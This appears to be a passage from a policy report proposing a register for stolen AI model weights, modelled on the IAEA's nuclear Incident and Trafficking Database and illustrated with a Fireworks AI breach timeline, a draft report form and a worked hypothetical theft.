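The breach at Fireworks AI shows how long it can take to discover that an intruder reached any weights. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's notices with those of its customers. Further dates appear in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the Taiwanese news site report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), and the reports by Claims Journal and 杨.

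| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that somebody is using its internal credentials without authority, and starts containment | David |
| 7 October | Fireworks begins to notify customers; somebody uses compromised credentials to reach Uber's data | 林; David |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first notice: the intruder reached some customers' stored secrets, but there is no evidence of access to their models or datasets; Uber learns of the breach and cuts its data connections | 杨; David |
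| 23 October | Attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosts research machines for Fireworks | Greig |
| 24 October | An intruder uses that provider to reach the development machines and run an unauthorised program; Fireworks detects this the same day | Greig; 杨 |
| 2 November | Fireworks notifies Notion, a customer that makes workplace software | Greig |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders may have reached its customers' data | Greig |
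| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an update: for a limited set of accounts, the breach affected secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Claims Journal |

The notices of 9 October and 9 November do not strictly contradict each other, because the first said only that Fireworks had found no evidence three days into an investigation. Fireworks later brought in Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and evidence emerged. Claims Journal links the finding about incomplete models to the first intrusion, so the weights had apparently already been exposed when Fireworks published its first notice. A reader who took "no evidence of access" to mean "no access" would have been wrong for 31 days. A registry entry based on the first notice should therefore have listed the copying of weights as unresolved, with a date for review.

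Fireworks has not publicly named the owners of the weights. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* lists the coding company's losses, including records of coding sessions, archived source code, customer support data and credentials, but does not list any weights. According to Greig, Notion used Fireworks to classify data and run open-weight models. Notion has also reported losing customer data but not weights. The owners may be among Fireworks' more than 10,000 other customers.

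It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. It could refer to a model saved halfway through training, which may run well, or to half of a finished model's file, which probably won't run. The published accounts don't establish that the intruder kept a copy of the weights rather than just having access to them.

Two of the customers learned of the intrusion in different ways. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and the intruder entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials. David reports that Uber's alerts never went off and that it learned of the breach from Fireworks two days later. Uber's data was read the day after Fireworks had begun containment. Cursor detected the unauthorised activity through its own monitoring, but the intruder still used a stolen credential on 29 October to plant a malicious program in Cursor's extension marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.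 David cautions that the public statements do not confirm that a single intrusion caused all the customers' losses.

Fireworks blamed the first intrusion on criminals who resell access to AI models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Victims of this crime are billed for the stolen usage. Greig quotes Google's investigators, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and, at some organisations, a total of $1 million before anyone cut off access. Someone who has the weights can run them on other computers and pay for the electricity, so the developer gets no bill and loses one of the more reliable signs that something is wrong.

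### Thirteen minutes against two days

Real companies have taken much longer to notice an intruder than the 800 seconds that the hypothetical intruder needs to copy the model. At TinaCloud, the intruder began misusing the stolen keys at 16:33 on 13 December 2024, and the company detected the misuse at 19:05 on 15 December, about 50 and a half hours later. The hypothetical intruder could have copied the model 227 times in that period. TinaCloud's intruder also interfered with the company's outgoing email, which gave somebody a chance to notice, but a thief can copy a file without disturbing anything.

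Uber's two-day delay would have been long enough to make about 216 copies. The victims chose or had to disclose both incidents, so these cases don't show how long the delay typically is. The delay at Fireworks may have been longer, since the company has not explained how the intruder first obtained the credentials.

The exact number hardly matters after the first copy. It matters more whether anything interrupts the transfer, and because the transfer takes only 13 minutes, the block has to be automatic. If software cut the connection after 50 gigabytes, the intruder would have 5% of the file after 40 seconds of copying. If the software only alerted an engineer, who looked at the message ten minutes later, the intruder would have three-quarters of it.

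The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, since turning the metal or powder into bomb parts takes days or weeks. A stolen model needs no such processing and can run the same day once the holder has suitable chips and the architecture, which leaves less time to detect the theft.

Legal reporting deadlines don't shorten the delay between a theft and its discovery, because they start only when the developer discovers the theft or has reason to believe one occurred. With a delay like TinaCloud's and a 72-hour deadline, an authority might not receive the first report until five days after the theft.

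### Detection by governments

A government might learn of a theft before the developer does, for instance from its intelligence services. Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three hypothetical AI emergencies, including the theft of weights. In the theft scenario, a developer has paused work on a very powerful model because its safeguards are not ready. The intelligence services have some signs that foreign states know about the model and may be planning an attack. A foreign state then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build stronger systems without adequate safeguards.

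According to the study, the best hope is to detect a theft while it is being planned. Intelligence officers might notice revealing internet traffic or messages between foreign agents, or somebody might find a clue in public information. The study acknowledges that a theft is easier to detect once it has happened, but the knowledge is less useful by then. The government would have few options, because nobody can "unrelease" the weights and the government might need everyone who holds them to cooperate. The study therefore recommends that governments focus mainly on prevention.

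This is persuasive for a hostile state that wants the model for itself. It is less persuasive for a criminal who has not yet found a buyer, or an employee with a copy on a disk at home, because a few days' warning could make a real difference in those cases. The scenario is meant only to be plausible and includes no estimate of how likely such a theft is.

Several of the study's recommendations would also help detect a theft after it has happened. It proposes regular interviews with staff at the leading developers, perhaps monthly, and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency. In another of its scenarios, worried employees do not know whom to contact. An engineer who noticed an odd transfer but whose manager preferred to wait might have the same difficulty.

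It also recommends placing government auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An auditor could compare the list of authorised copies with the copies on the machines, test whether the transfer alarms work, and read access records that the company did not want to examine closely. This is fairly similar to what IAEA inspectors do when they check a plant's books against its stock. The auditor would still depend on what the systems had recorded, so neither the company nor the government would detect a thief who left no trace in the records.

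## Filing a report and deciding who may see it

A report of a loss has to reach people who can use it, and preferably not potential buyers of the stolen material. The ITDB passes every report through an official in each country and restricts what others can read. Most of its procedure would suit stolen weights fairly well, although some entries on the form would need to be redefined.

### The path of one report

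The IAEA's board asked for a database in March 1995, and in August the agency invited states to send reports. Some of the first reports described incidents from as early as 1992. States sent reports by fax for years, until a secure website replaced fax between 2011 and 2017. Gredinger (2024), in *The Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, describes the usual route. Police, customs or a regulator inform their country's point of contact, who reports to the IAEA staff running the database (the secretariat). The secretariat then sends the report to the contacts in all other participating countries.

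When the builder's van is stolen with the density gauge inside, the builder tells the police about the van and the nuclear regulator about the gauge. The police and the regulator may then each inform the point of contact. According to the IAEA's 2023 guidelines, the contact should check the facts, combine what the various authorities know and get permission to send the combined information. Combining it includes recognising that the two reports describe one theft. Sometimes the contact hears nothing, because police tell only the courts about a case they are investigating. The guidelines therefore advise contacts to include the police in their national network.

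The contact then fills in the incident notification form. Besides a short account of the facts, it needs at least:

- the date of the incident (12 May, say);
- the location (the town where the builder parked the van);
- the group (Group II, because the thief's motive is unknown);
- the type of incident, from a list of 14 (theft);
- the material, if known (a sealed caesium-137 source);
- whether anyone has recovered the material or otherwise brought it back under control (no).

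The database gives the incident a reference number, and the secretariat notifies the other contacts. A contact in a neighbouring country can forward the report to customs officers or scrap dealers, and each country decides who receives which reports. Canada, for example, sends reports of Group I and II incidents to a list of mostly police, intelligence and border officers, and reports from all three groups to a smaller set of people who look for lessons in them.

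When the police find the gauge, the first contact edits the original entry, moves it to Group III and marks the source as recovered. The entry is linked to the country rather than the official who wrote it, so a successor can update it years later.

Contacts can report small, frequent incidents in quarterly batches on a shorter form. The form covers only Group III incidents that involve contaminated goods or weak sources and are not thefts. A register of weights could use a similar form for failed attempts to access a model file.

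### Why governments are willing to share

Reporting is voluntary, and a state that reports keeps some control over the information. In 1996, a year after the database started, the IAEA split the form in two so that states could withhold part of it. Part 1 contains the six basic entries listed above. Part 2 describes what happened and other circumstances, such as the type of thief and the status of the investigation.

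Other participating governments and other IAEA departments normally receive both parts. If the reporting state restricts Part 2, they see only Part 1 until it lifts the restriction. A government can therefore report a missing source at once and add the details after any trial. International organisations never receive Part 2. Those with access to Part 1 include Interpol, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Customs Organisation, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

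Everything in the reports is for official use only. Each country can have at most five users of the restricted website, including its contacts. Countries should not publish each other's data without consent, and reports leave out personal information about anyone involved, including suspects. The public gets mainly totals, such as the 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The IAEA can also give the media basic facts about a trafficking case when it thinks this is appropriate, but the public cannot look up details of individual incidents, such as which hospital lost a source.

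In 2003 the IAEA moved the database from its safeguards department, which inspects governments, to a new nuclear security office. The guidelines give no reason. A government may find it easier to admit a loss to an office that does not inspect it, though the safeguards department still receives the reports.

Membership has grown steadily under these rules. The database had 95 participating states at the end of 2006, according to an IAEA manual, and 138 at the end of 2018, according to an IAEA fact sheet (2019). It now has 145, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of this growth is due to confidentiality, since joining also gives a state access to everyone else's reports.

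The same rules would protect reports of stolen weights less. A total of several thousand incidents reveals little about any one of them, but if a register published "one theft this year", journalists would soon be calling every frontier developer. The register could publish totals only every few years, or count only thefts that are already public.

The number of readers is also a concern. With 145 states and up to five users each, as many as 725 people could have access to a report before anyone forwards it. The 2019 fact sheet lists China, Iran, Russia and the United States as participants. Such wide access matters little for a stolen density gauge, because few governments want one. But a government that learned criminals had a powerful model might try to buy a copy, and the developer would have no way of noticing the sale.

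### An alarm and a record need separate channels

The database's terms of reference encourage states to report within 24 hours if possible, but the guidelines say this is "rarely accomplished in practice". They define a timely report as one that arrives as soon as the contact has enough accurate information to complete the form, which can take much longer than a day.

The published figures also suggest long delays in reporting. The 2019 fact sheet said its counts for 2017 and 2018 were likely to rise, because investigations take time and states report late. For 2025 the IAEA recorded 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, and it attributed the increase to retrospective reporting, according to NucNet.

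The guidelines also state that the IAEA did not design the database as an alert system or an emergency tool. The agency runs a separate secure website around the clock for urgent messages. A lost source may belong in either system, and each state decides case by case. This can be confusing, and in 2022 the IAEA held a webinar on reporting to both. If different officials manage the two systems in one country, the guidelines recommend that they stay in close touch.

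Separating the alarm from the record is worth the extra work, because checking a report for accuracy delays it. An alarm that arrives within the hour can be useful even if half of it is wrong, provided it reaches someone who can act. A record should be accurate, use the same categories as other entries and remain open to correction for years. An official with only one form for both will either delay the alarm to check it or fill the record with guesses.

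In the invented theft, the alarm might contain only the time, the amount of data and the address of the computer that received the data. The developer would send the alarm to the company running that computer and to the local police, who might still be able to freeze the machine and would not need to know which model was involved. The record would follow with the model's identity, hash and abilities, and could leave out the address of a server that the thief had since abandoned. If the alarm proved false, the developer would withdraw it, and no theft would have been entered on the register.

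People forget to update records. According to the manual, about 60% of the thefts reported up to 2006 had no later report of a recovery. The 2019 fact sheet describes the same gap for most incidents involving the weaker categories of source. Another country cannot tell from such an entry whether the source is still missing or has been recovered without the contact updating the record. A register of weights should therefore give every open entry a review date and send the contact a reminder.

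### How a report can advertise stolen goods

The IAEA guidance document *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* warns that sensitive information may help people planning a malicious act. Information about stolen goods may help a buyer.

According to the IAEA manual, most nuclear smugglers on record up to 2006 had no buyer when they started, and police often caught them while they were looking for one. Press reports say the sellers of the uranium seized in Prague in December 1994 had searched for months before they took a sample to a possible buyer at a restaurant. After he left, police, apparently tipped off by an anonymous caller, arrested the sellers and found the uranium on the back seat of their car.

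A seller takes a risk with every stranger he approaches. A public notice announcing the theft of a particular model and listing its abilities would largely advertise the weights for him. He could also sell them to every buyer who answered, whereas the Prague sellers could have sold their uranium only once.

Publishing the hash would make matters worse. A wary buyer could ask for a small piece of the model, compute its hash and compare it with the official one before paying for the rest. Without an official hash, the buyer has to get the model running or trust a criminal. Fraudulent offers make buyers more cautious, and an official hash would remove much of that caution.

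The thief can read the notice too. If he learned that investigators had traced the file to a server in Finland, he would move it.

If a theft is kept secret, hosting companies can't block the stolen file because they don't know to look for it. Governments could give these companies the file's hash in confidence, much as the ITDB guidelines suggest telling metal recyclers about some missing sources. A researcher who finds a suspicious file could write to a permanent reporting address, which the register can publish without mentioning any theft. Once anyone can download the weights, secrecy protects little, so the model's name and hash should be made public.

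A developer can still publish the facts itself. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to both the public and the EU's AI Office. A company making both disclosures should decide what to leave out of the public one before writing either.

### A report form for weights

The ITDB's "material" entry for a radioactive source lets an expert judge the danger from the isotope and its activity, and lets a contact compare the markings or a photograph with something the police have seized. Weights have no serial number stamped on them, so a report of their theft needs several entries in place of that one. In the proposed form below, "governments" means those taking part in the register, which could pass an entry on to companies that need it.

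| Field | What to enter | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, version, whether the developer has released it, any special fine-tuning | Governments; everyone once the file is openly available |
| File size and format | Total size, number of files, bytes per weight | Governments; everyone once the file is openly available |
| Completeness | All, part or unknown; whether copying is confirmed, suspected or ruled out | Governments |
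| Code and keys | Whether the thief also took the architecture, the code that runs the model, decryption keys or passwords | Governments; nobody sees the keys and passwords themselves |
| Hash | One for each file | Governments; everyone once the file is openly available |
| Fingerprint test | Whether a test exists and who can run it | Governments; nobody sees the method |
| Dangerous capabilities | The field, such as hacking or biology, and a rough level | Governments, unless the reporting state restricts it; nobody sees the detailed test results |
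| Last confirmed control | The latest time up to which the developer can rule out an unauthorised copy | Governments |
| Suspected holder | Country or organisation, and the strength of the evidence | Only governments that the reporting state chooses; nobody sees the names of individuals |

"Nobody" here means that no one can see the fingerprint method through the register. The developer knows how its test works and may have to explain it to a court or a trusted laboratory. If the method were in a database with hundreds of users, a thief might learn which traits of the model to alter.

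The *code and keys* entry affects how urgent the case is. A thief who took an encrypted file without the key can't read it, but one who stole a password may come back.

For a radioactive source, *last confirmed control* is the last time somebody saw it in the storeroom. Weights can be copied while the original file stays in place, so the developer has to work out from its records the latest time at which it can be sure nobody had made a copy. That time may move earlier as the investigation proceeds.

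The *suspected holder* is the hardest entry to share, because the suspect may be a member of the register. A state that restricts Part 2 of an ITDB report hides it from every other member and cannot exclude just one. The state would do better to leave a suspected government off the form and tell chosen partners directly, which the ITDB guidelines allow. By contrast, American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. That probably did them less harm than naming a thief would, since nobody was trying to find a stolen file before the suspect hid it.

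Three of the ITDB's existing rules also need changes:

- **Location.** The ITDB lists an incident under the country where it happened. A developer in one country may keep its weights on a machine in another, so the form should name both.
- **Recovery.** The form should record how many copies investigators have found, and should not let an official close the entry because they found one.
- **Duplicates.** ITDB contacts try to prevent two entries for the same incident. If police in two countries each find a stolen model, however, there may be two copies, and each find deserves an entry with a link to the original theft.

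### The form for the invented theft

Suppose the intruder starts copying at 02:10 on 9 March and finishes at 02:23. An engineer notices the traffic at 08:30, and the developer sends the alarm. It then reports to its government's contact, who files a first notice at 15:00. An update follows on 20 March.

The developer stores the model as 200 files of 5 gigabytes each. A computer that reads one gigabyte per second can compute all 200 hashes in about 17 minutes, so the developer can include them in the first notice.

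| Field | First notice, 9 March | Update, 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | 9 March, 02:10 to 02:23; data centre in the developer's own country | No change |
| Group | Group I | No change |
| Model and version | "Model K", version 2, unreleased | No change |
| File size and format | 1 terabyte in 200 files; one byte per weight | No change |
| Completeness | Unknown, but about 1 terabyte left the machine; copying suspected | All 200 files; copying confirmed |
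| Code and keys | Unknown | Architecture and code taken; files not encrypted; one password stolen, since cancelled |
| Hash | 200 hashes attached | No change |
| Fingerprint test | Developer can run one | A national laboratory can run it too |
| Dangerous capabilities | Hacking: high; biology: tests unfinished | Hacking: high; biology: moderate |
| Last confirmed control | 9 March, 02:10 | 28 February |
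| Suspected holder | Unknown | Unidentified customer who rented a server abroad |
| Copies found | None | None; number in existence unknown |
| Next review | 16 March | 20 April |

The contact can file within hours because the form accepts "unknown" as an answer about completeness. If it required a confirmed answer, other governments might have heard nothing for eleven days.

The most important correction is to the date of last confirmed control, because investigators found that the intruder first used the stolen password on 28 February, nine days before the big transfer. At a slow 33 gigabytes a day, he could have taken about 300 gigabytes in that time without setting off an alarm. A hosting company that has searched its records from 9 March onwards now has to search again from 28 February.

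The reporting government restricts the entry on dangerous capabilities, so the other members do not learn how good Model K is at hacking. It tells only the country where the rented server is located about the suspected holder. The public sees nothing on either date. If Model K appeared on a file-sharing site in April, the contact would update the entry again and release the name, size, format and hashes to everyone.

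## Getting members to report and reading the record

In 2025, 34 of the 145 states in the ITDB sent at least one report. The other 111 sent none, and readers of the database can't tell whether each of them lost nothing, missed a loss, or chose not to report one. A register of stolen weights would start with far fewer members and incidents, so a single silent company could distort it badly.

### Thirty-three years of incidents

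At the end of 2025 the ITDB contained 4,626 incidents, according to Nuclear Engineering International:

| Group | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| I: connected with trafficking or malicious use, or likely to be | 359 | 8% |
| II: intent undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| III: not connected, or unlikely to be | 3,147 | 68% |

States reported 168 incidents in 2023 (IAEA, 2024) and 147 in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA thought only three of the 147 were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, about 61% more than in 2024, and the IAEA attributes the increase mainly to late reports of older cases.

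The running totals fit this explanation. The IAEA had recorded 4,243 incidents by the end of 2023. Adding 147 gives 4,390, its total a year later, and adding 236 gives 4,626. So the yearly figures seem to count incidents by when they are reported. If a source vanished in 2015 and the government reported it in 2025, it would count towards 2025.

A single country's list can also contain wrong dates. *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* (Pashby, 2026) draws on a list from the British Home Office of the eight incidents it had reported to the ITDB over about ten years. One is the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer who was poisoned with polonium-210 in London in 2006. The list dates it to 2016, perhaps because a public inquiry published its findings that year.

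### Why more reports may not mean more thefts

A theft enters a register only if somebody notices it and then reports it:

recorded thefts = thefts × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose thieves steal 20 models in one year, developers notice half of the thefts, and they report 40% of those they notice. The register gains four entries. The next year thieves steal only 16 models, but developers notice 75% of the thefts and report half of those, so the register gains six. The number of new entries has risen by half even though thefts have fallen by a fifth.

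Nuclear figures have changed for similar reasons. Reports to the ITDB climbed until 2007 and have since averaged about 180 a year. Nuclear Engineering International attributes a notable jump in 2006 and 2007 to one state that changed its reporting practice. According to Power Technology, the IAEA reclassified its historic data in 2017, so older published figures are not directly comparable with newer ones.

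A database at the University of Salzburg, which includes cases from press reports, recorded 860 cases in its first decade and 1,582 between 2001 and 2009. Zaitseva (2010), in *Nuclear Trafficking*, attributes the increase mainly to people looking harder. After the attacks of September 2001, governments worried more about nuclear terrorism, installed radiation detectors at borders, searched for abandoned radioactive sources and reported more to the IAEA. Border checks produced 64 cases in the 1990s and 454 in the following decade. Most of the new cases involved contaminated scrap or stray sources, because a careful smuggler can avoid a detector.

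The record depends just as much on police effort. Police or intelligence work uncovered almost all the known attempts to sell material, often with an undercover officer posing as a buyer. In 1994 a seller flew nuclear material from Moscow to Munich on a passenger flight for one such officer. Critics complained that the police were creating the trade they wanted to stop, and Germany banned these operations. The number of stings a year in the Salzburg data has since fallen by about half. A drop in recorded sales could therefore mean that there are fewer sellers or that the police are running fewer stings.

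The same caution would apply to weights. If a register went from two entries to six in the year after a reporting law took effect, the most likely explanation would be that the law had increased reporting, not that thefts had increased.

### What the record taught about transport

Proportions within the record can be more informative than totals. Of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts that states reported between 1993 and 2025, almost 55% happened during authorised transport. The IAEA put the share for the most recent decade at about 65% in its release for 2024 and nearly 70% a year later. In more than 59% of the transport cases, nobody has recovered the material. The IAEA has used these figures to press governments for better transport security.

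Some news reports garbled the number of unrecovered cases. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026) gave it as 400, and Environment Africa Magazine (2026) as over 400. The percentages give a different answer:

- thefts in transport: 55% of 730 ≈ 402
- of these, unrecovered: 59% of 402 ≈ 237

The figure of 400 must be the number of transport thefts. If it were the number of unrecovered cases, there would have been about 678 thefts in transport, or 93% of all thefts. The confusion probably comes from a sentence, which Nuclear Engineering International also printed, that puts "about 400 incidents" in brackets straight after the 59%.

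Even 237 may be too high, since officials sometimes forget to record a recovery. A large share of thefts happen in transport, but that does not make any one journey dangerous. The American Nuclear Society cites an IAEA estimate of 20 million shipments a year. At that rate, states have reported fewer than one transport theft per million shipments.

States have learned much less about why thieves take the material. According to the IAEA fact sheet that Pashby quotes, the intent behind 86.6% of thefts remains undetermined, and Physics Today reports that nearly 4% had a confirmed link to trafficking. The number of successful sales is unknown. A register of stolen weights is likely to have similar gaps, because investigators will often find out how an intruder got in but never learn who bought the file.

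The location of a theft is easier to establish and might be just as useful. In the LLaMA, Mistral and Fireworks AI cases, somebody other than the developer apparently held the weights. Three cases are too few for a percentage, but the report form should record who held the copy: the developer, a host, a customer, a researcher, or a carrier between two of them. Twenty entries would probably be enough to show a pattern as strong as the nuclear one.

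### Checking an official record against public sources

Researchers have tested the ITDB by building their own lists of incidents. The American James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) searched official notices and media reports in eleven languages and found 1,558 incidents between 2013 and 2021. Meyer notes in *Overview of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* that CNS and the IAEA used to have similar yearly totals. But for 2020 and 2021 combined, CNS found 352 incidents and the IAEA had 231.

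CNS recorded 150 incidents in the United States alone in 2021, while the ITDB recorded 120 worldwide. Late reports to the IAEA and differences between the two databases' rules may explain part of the gap, but governments probably also leave many minor cases out of their reports.

The CNS list has a different bias, towards countries that publish their incidents. Only six do so routinely (Belgium, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States), which is why American incidents make up 89% of its total for 2021. A Russian government agency counted 209 cases of lost control over radiation sources in 2018 and 192 in 2019, while CNS, relying on the media, found only 50 Russian incidents in nine years. The Russian count includes some events that CNS would exclude, such as travellers who set off radiation alarms at the border, but the difference is too big for those events to be the main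 reason.

The omissions are more serious for weapons-usable material. By 2010, governments had confirmed to the IAEA 19 incidents with highly enriched uranium or plutonium, totalling about 8.25 kg. Zaitseva lists seven more credible cases from public sources that the states concerned had not confirmed. These involved 30.8 kg, so the official record was missing almost four-fifths of the combined total. Six of the seven happened in Russia and one in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. One was the theft at Luch, which the ITDB would have left out anyway because its count starts in 1993. In the largest case, the Russian security service stopped employees of a plant in the Chelyabinsk region from taking 18.5 kg.

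Public sources also contain rumours. The Salzburg database held 50 cases of weapons-usable material, but its compilers considered only 26 credible. An official register is likely to omit cases, and a public one is likely to omit some and include false ones, which is a reason to keep both and compare them. This comparison has become harder in the nuclear field because CNS stopped updating its database in February 2023.

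### What AI organisations collect now

Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents, but none keeps a register of stolen weights. The AI Incident Database, an independent public collection, accepts submissions from anyone about harm or near-harm from AI systems, mostly with news articles as evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically identifies AI incidents and hazards in the news. Both could list a theft reported in the news, but neither would include one that the developer kept secret.

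The nearest thing to a private channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and flaws in models and their safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Members may share who the attackers might be, how they got in, and technical traces that others can search for. A member could therefore warn its rivals about an intruder's methods without admitting that it had lost a model.

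The forum reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information, but gives no numbers. Meserole (2026), its director, told Congress in June that the forum keeps this channel private and publishes other material on its website. It plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, which would help. Neither Mistral nor Fireworks AI is a member.

Public authorities collect reports of only some weight thefts. California's emergency office receives them only when somebody has died or been injured. The EU's AI Office should also receive reports of thefts that hurt nobody, at least from companies that signed the code of practice. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It also directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the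 cybersecurity agency CISA to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry. According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, the clearinghouse is meant to find flaws in software and ways to fix them. Such a clearinghouse could warn a developer about a flaw in its servers, but it is not set up to record what a thief took.

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The list does not include a duty to report stolen weights, although an auditor of internal controls could reasonably ask who can copy the weights. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*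 reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding, and a binding version would be an obvious place for a rule on theft.

### Choosing a keeper

| Keeper | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National agency | Can compel reports and call on the police and intelligence services | Reaches only companies under its own law; other governments may distrust it |
| Industry body | Already has secure channels and the trust of its members' engineers | Cannot compel anyone; the companies with something to hide control it |
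| International organisation | Can connect a theft in one country with a copy found in another | Takes years to set up; a member may be the thief |
| Independent group | Can contradict companies and governments in public | Learns only what has leaked out; may stop work, as CNS did |

A national agency seems to be the best place for a company to report a theft first, because theft is a crime and the agency can bring in the police the same day. The agency should keep the register in a different office from the one that fines companies, much as the IAEA moved the ITDB out of its inspection department. National agencies could then exchange entries, as the ITDB's points of contact do, starting with a few governments that trust one another.

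The IAEA's guidelines advise each country to keep a national registry that also includes incidents it has not yet reported to the ITDB, for example because it is still gathering facts. This practice would work well for weights, because an agency could record a suspected theft immediately and decide later what to tell other countries. The ITDB also accepts reports from states that have not joined, though they cannot read other states' reports. A register for weights should likewise accept reports from any hosting company or foreign government.

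The industry forum could keep handling failed attacks and new methods, which engineers want to discuss quickly and candidly. An independent group would be most useful for checking the official totals against cases it has found itself.

### Why a victim might say nothing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for their competitors. A developer whose best model is stolen has all these fears. Customers may sue, investors may sell their shares, and rivals may use the news to win contracts.

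Some invented figures show how a company might decide whether to report a theft. Suppose that news of the theft would cost the developer of Model K and its investors $50 million. The fine for concealing it is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under New York's and Illinois's AI laws. Let *p* be the chance that the theft becomes public if the developer stays silent. Amounts in the calculation are in millions of dollars.

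- If the report is public, reporting costs 50 and silence costs 51*p* on average. Reporting is cheaper only if *p* is above 98%.
- If the report is confidential and takes $100,000 of staff and legal time, reporting costs 0.1 + 50*p*, because the news may still get out some other way. This is less than 51*p* once *p* is above 10%.
- If there is also a 2% chance that the register itself leaks, reporting costs 1.1 + 49*p*, and *p* has to be above 55%.

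Confidentiality makes an enormous difference here, and a small risk of a leak undoes much of it. The number of people who can read an entry therefore affects whether companies will write one. But with no fine at all, even a perfectly confidential report costs the developer $100,000 and brings it nothing. It needs either a penalty for silence or something in return, such as help with the investigation or warnings from other victims. (A real company might also fear that a cover-up would make the eventual headlines worse, which favours reporting.)

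Legal protection could further reduce the risk of reporting. A law could stop courts and regulators from using the report itself as evidence against the company, while leaving it liable for negligence that others can prove independently. Without that exception, a careless company could escape liability just by filing a report.

Anonymity is a weaker remedy. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot is hard to identify among many thousands of others, but the Frontier Model Forum has six members, and a report about an unreleased model with one trillion weights might identify its owner to anyone in the industry. Anonymous reports would work better for methods of attack, where readers need to know which software failed but not whose it was.

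Governments have further reasons to stay silent. If a government learned of a theft from an agent or an intercepted message, reporting it might expose the source. It might also prefer to watch the thief for a while. A government that stole the weights itself will not report the theft, even if promised confidentiality. Zaitseva describes a comparable silence in the nuclear field, where investigators traced uranium and plutonium seized in Germany, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, France and Georgia to Russia, but the Russian authorities never confirmed the origin.

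### Voluntary or compulsory reports

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that the ITDB has attracted 145 states without requiring any of them to report. A treaty that required reports might have had far fewer members, and the states with the most to hide could have stayed out. Companies may also be more candid when no lawyer has to decide whether an event meets a legal definition. For this reason, the forum wants to keep reporting of near misses and early warning signs voluntary. It argues that broad mandates would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies will share less with one another if sharing triggers a duty to report to the state.

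A mandate would bind the forum's member companies, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. Their argument is still sound for failed attacks, but it is much weaker for completed thefts, which victims have the strongest reasons to conceal. With a voluntary register, companies would probably report mainly the thefts that were about to become public anyway.

A sensible rule would require companies to report any theft of frontier weights that they have confirmed or reasonably suspect, and let them choose whether to report failed attempts. Governments can impose this requirement on companies they can regulate. Reporting between governments will have to remain voluntary for now, because no authority could punish a state that did not report.

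Companies could also send a short return every three months, signed by a named executive, even when they have nothing to report. Ten developers would produce 40 returns a year, which is very little work. If the register were empty, ten executives would have signed statements that they had nothing to report, and any who signed a false one would be taking a personal risk. Executives cannot report a theft that nobody has noticed, so the return should also state when the company last tested its alarms.

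The forum also points out that, under either system, receiving reports does not give an agency the means to act on them. An office with two staff and no contacts at the hosting companies would record incidents but could do little about them.

### Judging a register without counting its entries

The number of reports can rise when security improves, so a register needs other measures of success, the simplest of which is delay. In the invented case, the developer noticed the big transfer 6 hours and 20 minutes after it began, and its government filed the first notice six and a half hours after that. Investigators later dated the first intrusion to 28 February, nine days before it was discovered. A register should publish both the original delay and the revised one.

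*Coverage* is harder to measure, but an independent list allows a rough estimate. Suppose the official register contains 12 thefts, an independent group has found 10, and six are on both lists. The register therefore contains 60% of the thefts the group found. If it contains the same share of all thefts, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four thefts are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a theft more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because both lists tend to include famous thefts and omit unnoticed ones, so the true total would probably be higher than 20.

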